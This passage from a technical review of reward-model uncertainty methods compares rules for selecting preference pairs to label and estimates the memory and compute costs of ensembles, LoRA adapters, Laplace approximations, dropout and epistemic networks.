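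In a small trial, six people labelled pairs for the medium maze. Random choice scored 119.8 on average, ensemble disagreement 117.3 and dropout disagreement 105.8, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Each method could choose only from 100 pairs per person, which limited how much a good selection rule could help.

### When a large gap in quality matters more

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty-based rules for choosing response pairs with simpler rules on language data. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote one response each. A rule picked two responses, using 20 small heads on a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and a large Qwen3 model labelled the pair. The researchers used the labelled pairs to train a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and a language model, which they trained with DPO and tested on four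 other benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four sets of prompts.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two | 28 | 4 |
| InfoMax | the widest range of plausible preference probabilities | 29 | 2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two likely best responses | 23 | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | a likely best response and its strongest rival | 22 | 1 |
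| DRTS | a likely best and a likely worst response | 31 | 11 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap in quality | 32 | 11 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst by the labelling model's own scores | 33 | 12 |

The rules designed to select pairs with a large quality gap did best. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a clearer training signal than two strong answers do. On one set of prompts, the preferred and rejected responses averaged 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5 when chosen by double Thompson sampling, and 4.75 and 1.97 when chosen by DRTS.

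It is unclear whether uncertainty contributed to the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB. MaxMin did slightly better without any uncertainty estimate, although it needs a score for all 30 responses. The experiments lack a control that picks the responses with the highest and lowest average scores across the heads. That rule might do just as well, because Skywork had already trained the backbone on millions of comparisons.

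The size of the advantage is uncertain too. On one set of prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the reward model by 31.2 and 33.9 points in the main comparison, but by only 27.7 and 28.2 on average when the researchers repeated it with five seeds. Random choice improved it by 27.8. The repeats may have used different settings, but tuning could also explain part of the drop. The researchers used benchmark results to choose among up to 12 combinations of settings for each rule, but did not tune random choice. Given the variation between seeds reported for DRTS, the best of 12 equally good runs would exceed the average by about 4 points by chance. The gains in the language model held up better over five seeds, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, compared with 4.6 for random choice.

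The design puts the uncertainty rules at a disadvantage because the heads measure the Skywork model's epistemic uncertainty, but the labels train different models. Those models start out having learned much less about human preferences, so a comparison that is easy for the Skywork model may still be very useful for training them.

The rules also use a separate range of plausible scores for each response, so this version of InfoMax can treat a pair as highly informative when the two responses merely share their uncertainty. The DeepMind versions avoid this by using the same head to score both responses in a pair, or to rank all the candidates.

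The conflicting results on double Thompson sampling may also come from different goals. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how well a reward model picks the best of 100 responses from one language model, which depends on ranking the top candidates correctly. Training on comparisons between those candidates helps with that task, but it is less useful for teaching a language model to avoid bad answers.

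### Does saving labels show that uncertainty tracks error?

Label savings don't reliably show whether uncertainty estimates track a reward model's errors. The uncertainties from Gleave and Irving's ensembles correlated weakly with error, but using them to choose labels saved none. MaxMin uses no uncertainty estimate, yet it produced better training data than random choice. The comparison between double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration is stronger evidence, because both explore but only double Thompson sampling uses uncertainty estimates. However, it shows only that the uncertainty helped find good responses, not that it was largest where the reward model was most wrong.

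Both DeepMind teams could have tested this with little extra work, because their simulated raters calculate an exact preference probability for any pair. Before each round of labelling, the teams could have recorded the variance across heads and the error of the average prediction for every candidate pair, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. Neither paper reports this test. Repeating it each round would also show whether the uncertainty stays accurate as labels accumulate, which a single test at the end of training can't do.

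A search found no study that uses the same data to compare an epistemic neural network with a Laplace approximation or an ensemble of complete models for choosing which comparisons to label for a language reward model. The closest is *RewardUQ*, which used the same comparisons to train a Bayesian linear head and anchored heads like those of Dwaracherla and colleagues, but did not let either method choose which comparisons to label. Melikidze and colleagues list other uncertainty estimates as future work. They built their selection system on the *RewardUQ* code, which means much of the software needed for such a study already exists.

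## What does each method cost in memory, training and inference?

A reward model's backbone accounts for nearly all of its memory and compute. Uncertainty methods that need extra copies of the backbone, or extra passes through it, therefore add much more memory or compute than methods that only add something on top of it.

A backbone with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so five complete copies occupy 80 GB. One pass over a prompt and response totaling 500 tokens takes about 4 trillion multiplications, roughly one per parameter for each token. If the backbone's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, a linear head adds only 4,096 multiplications.

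The table shows what each method adds to one reward model of this size. The numbers of heads, adapters and masks follow *RewardUQ*, and the epistemic network has the layer sizes Asghari and colleagues describe. The adapter count assumes rank-16 adapters on four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 36 layers.

| Method | Extra parameters | Training | Backbone passes per response | Can it upgrade an existing reward model? |
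|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five complete models | 32 billion (64 GB) | 5 full runs | 5 | No, it needs four more full runs |
| 8 LoRA adapters | 151 million (0.3 GB) | 8 adapters | 8 | Yes, after adapter training |
| 20 small heads | 11 million (22 MB) | heads only | 1 | Yes, after head training |
| Epistemic network, 100 pairs of small networks | 640 million (1.3 GB) | small networks only | 1 | Yes, after training the small networks |
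| Last-layer Laplace | 16.8 million matrix entries (67 MB at four bytes) | none, but one pass over the comparisons | 1 | Yes, with no retraining |
| Laplace over LoRA adapters | low-rank factors for each adapter | none after fine-tuning | 1 forward and 1 backward | Yes, if it has LoRA adapters |
| Dropout just before the head | none | 1 run with dropout | 1 | Only if its training used dropout |
| Dropout throughout the backbone | none | 1 run with dropout | 20 | Only if its training used dropout |
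| Dropout on a DPO policy | 8 billion (16 GB) for the reference model | 1 full policy run | 2, plus 19 extra output layers | No |

### Additions on top of the backbone

A small head with two hidden layers of 128 units has 4,096 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 weights, or about 541,000 parameters including biases. Twenty such heads have 10.8 million parameters. Each head runs only once per response, on the finished embedding, so together they need about 1/370,000 as many multiplications as the backbone. The last-layer Laplace formula multiplies the embedding by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which takes a similarly small amount of compute.

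Training with a frozen backbone also takes little compute because the developer can calculate every embedding once and store it. The 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback give 124,000 embeddings, which fit in 1 GB. The developer can then train another head or try another setting without running the backbone again. The savings add up during tuning, which repeats training for each combination of settings. *RewardUQ* searched over 27 combinations for the small heads on each starting model, and nine for the Bayesian head.

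Stored embeddings also weaken the case for leaving the comparison weights out of the Laplace matrix H, because recomputing H after a round of labelling then takes little compute. For 62,000 stored comparisons, recomputing H takes about 1 trillion multiplications, a quarter of what the backbone needs to read one 500-token response. If the developer retrains the backbone between rounds, all the embeddings change and the developer has to rebuild H whether or not it includes the weights.

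The epistemic network is the largest of these additions. Asghari and colleagues report that it increases the parameter count by well under 5%, but the layer sizes they describe would add more than that unless the embedding has fewer than about 2,600 numbers. With 4,096 numbers, the same layers would add 8% to the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter backbone. Running them would still take little compute, about 0.016% of the backbone's multiplications per response.

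### Why LoRA ensembles save memory but not passes

The members of a LoRA ensemble share their frozen weights, so the computer stores those weights once. But the first layer with an adapter gives a slightly different output for each member, so every later layer has to process eight different inputs, even where its own weights are identical for all members. *Soft Specialists* (2026), which trains LoRA ensembles of language models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the computer copies each input once per member and processes the copies together as one larger batch.

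*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared a 16-member LoRA ensemble with 16 complete models on image classification. The LoRA version had about 14 times fewer parameters and used 9 times less memory at inference. The memory saving is probably smaller than the parameter saving because each member still needs its own intermediate results. Inference was over five times faster, but the complete models ran one after another on single images, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Much of that speed advantage should disappear with large batches, because the two kinds of ensemble do roughly the same amount of arithmetic. Training times were similar.

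Placing the adapters late in the network reduces the number of passes. If only the last 6 of 36 layers have adapters, all eight members share the first 30 layers, and the total is about 2.2 full passes instead of 8. In *Perturb and Correct* (2026), an image model with 20 members that differed only in the final block processed 98.4 images a second, compared with 100.4 for the single model.

The savings come with a loss of diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues continued training partly trained language models in pairs, either with LoRA adapters or by updating all the parameters. The LoRA pairs disagreed two to four times less than the fully trained pairs. Even when the adapters' rank was raised to half the model's width, the LoRA pairs disagreed less than half as much. In a separate test, penalizing similarity increased disagreement but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled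 the benefit.

### When is dropout cheap?

Dropout adds no parameters, but the compute it needs at inference depends on where the masks are. A mask early in the backbone changes the input to every later layer, so 20 masks need 20 nearly complete passes. If the masks come just before a linear head, the backbone runs only once, and each further mask adds 4,096 multiplications.

The variant in *RewardUQ* also places its masks just before the last layer, but the model is a DPO policy, whose last layer is much larger than a reward model's head. For each response token, this layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the layer has 614 million weights, so 19 extra masks add about 12 billion multiplications per response token, more than the 8 billion in a full pass.

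The implicit reward also depends on the reference model, so the developer has to keep a second model of the same size in memory and run it on each new response. In total, the method needs about 28 billion multiplications per response token, 3.5 times as many as an ordinary reward model. Dropout doesn't affect the reference probabilities, so the developer can store and reuse them for a fixed dataset, but has to compute them for each new response during reinforcement learning.

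Rewards derived from a policy can be trained with less compute than this. *POETS* (2026) used an ensemble of policies, 16 by default, that branch from a shared trunk, and reported a total computational overhead of 7.7%. That percentage is low partly because generating responses takes the same time for any number of branches. Performance barely improved beyond eight branches.

### Measured costs

The ten reward models in Banerjee and colleagues' PPO experiment are linear heads on a single Gemma backbone with 2 billion parameters. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB on disk, the same as a model with one head, because the ten heads have only 20,480 weights in total. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ten complete models would take up roughly 90 GB.

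Training one complete model took 51 hours on four A40 GPUs, and training the heads on the frozen backbone took another 7. Ten complete models would have taken about 510 hours. The 7-hour run had half as many steps, so freezing the backbone made each step about 3.6 times faster. Reported GPU memory also fell from 12.68 GB to 6.12 GB. However, as with other linear heads on a frozen backbone, the heads' disagreement depends on stopping training early.

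Ahmed and colleagues describe large savings in memory and training time from using three heads instead of three complete models, but give no gigabytes or hours. Based on their settings, three complete models with 1.3 billion parameters each would need 7.8 GB at two bytes per parameter, while one backbone with three heads would need 2.6 GB. Each complete model trained for three epochs and the shared model for one, so the complete ensemble took nine passes over the data instead of one. Sharing the backbone accounts for a factor of three, and the shorter training accounts for the other factor of three.

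*RewardUQ* trained every model on one machine with four GH200 GPUs and 378 GB of GPU memory. It limited LoRA ensembles and dropout to backbones of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required, but it gives no timings for individual methods. Memory alone is unlikely to be the reason for the limit. Fully training an 8-billion-parameter policy requires storing the weights, gradients and two running optimizer averages, which take 64 GB at two bytes per value. The reference model adds 16 GB, and intermediate results add more. The number of runs was probably a bigger obstacle, since the search for the best dropout settings covered 27 combinations on each of six starting models, or 162 policies.

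Zhang and colleagues did not have enough memory to run PPO with three complete 7-billion-parameter reward models. At two bytes per parameter, those models need 42 GB, not counting the language model that PPO trains.

Using a reward model takes compute for generating responses as well as scoring them. Coste and colleagues spent about 700 hours of A100 GPU time generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 0.2 seconds per response. Generating a response takes a language model one pass per token, while a reward model scores the finished response in a single pass. An ensemble of five complete models multiplies scoring time by five but leaves generation time unchanged. If scoring takes a fifth of the total time with one reward model, an ensemble of five raises the total by 80%.

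### One larger model or several smaller ones?

A developer who has the resources for five complete reward models could use a single larger one instead. Larger pretrained models can often be downloaded from open families such as Qwen3, which *RewardUQ* used at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If no larger pretrained model is available, an ensemble has the advantage that Coste and colleagues described in 2023. It only requires fine-tuning copies of an existing model, while a larger reward model requires expensive pretraining.

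Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results allow a comparison between an ensemble and a single larger model at a roughly equal parameter count, although the study was not designed for this. Five of their reward models together have somewhat more parameters than one model of the next size up. The table rearranges their win rates, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble uses the plain mean of its members' scores.

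| Task | Comparison | Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | Five models, different pretraining seeds | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

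The larger model beat ordinary ensembles, whose members have different fine-tuning seeds, in all four rows, although the last difference is tiny. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds came closer to the larger model and beat it once, but they require five pretraining runs. The larger model's advantage was smaller at the larger sizes.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ensembles of two or three language models with a single model that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most ensembles predicted text with a higher loss than the single model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Some ensembles had a lower loss on specialized material such as music notation and chess games, where members disagree more.

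In the curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to public language models, doubling the number of parameters removes 12% to 20% of the reducible loss. Averaging two smaller models is the better choice only if it removes more than that. As models grow, the disagreement between them shrinks more slowly than the benefit of doubling, so they predict that ensembles will eventually be the better choice if both trends continue.

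An ensemble can take more compute to run than a single model that takes the same compute to train. The second comparison is between four models and one model with twice the parameters of each member, trained on twice the data. The single model takes as much compute to train as all four members together, but half as much to run.

These experiments test only averaging. In the closest equal-budget test of uncertainty penalties, the AdvPO group found that one 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than three 3-billion-parameter ones, though the advantage was clear only on summaries. Choosing a larger single model therefore still allows uncertainty estimates.

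A better starting model can also help without needing more memory or compute to run. The Skywork reward models that helped the frozen-backbone methods in *RewardUQ* are the same size as the Qwen3 models they came from, though they first had to be trained on preference pairs.

### Computation or labels?

An uncertainty method can also make up for its extra computation by reducing the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues reduced labels tenfold with models of about the same size, though online training accounted for part of the reduction.

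The information-directed algorithm needed fewer labels than the offline algorithm and also generated fewer responses. It generates 16 responses to each labelled prompt and 16 more to an unlabelled one, or 32 per label. The offline algorithm generates two for the rater and two more during policy training, or four per label. By this count, the information-directed algorithm's 20,000 labels took at most 640,000 responses, and the offline algorithm's 200,000 took about 800,000. The online algorithm without uncertainty also generates 32 responses per label, so the main extra work in using uncertainty is training and running the small networks.

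None of these experiments splits a fixed budget between labels and a larger reward model. Coste and colleagues varied the number of labels and the size of the reward model separately, and found that ensembles improved results further in both cases. This shows that an ensemble can add to the benefit of more labels, but not that it is better value than buying more labels. That depends on the price of a label, and a doctor's judgement costs far more than a simulated rater's.
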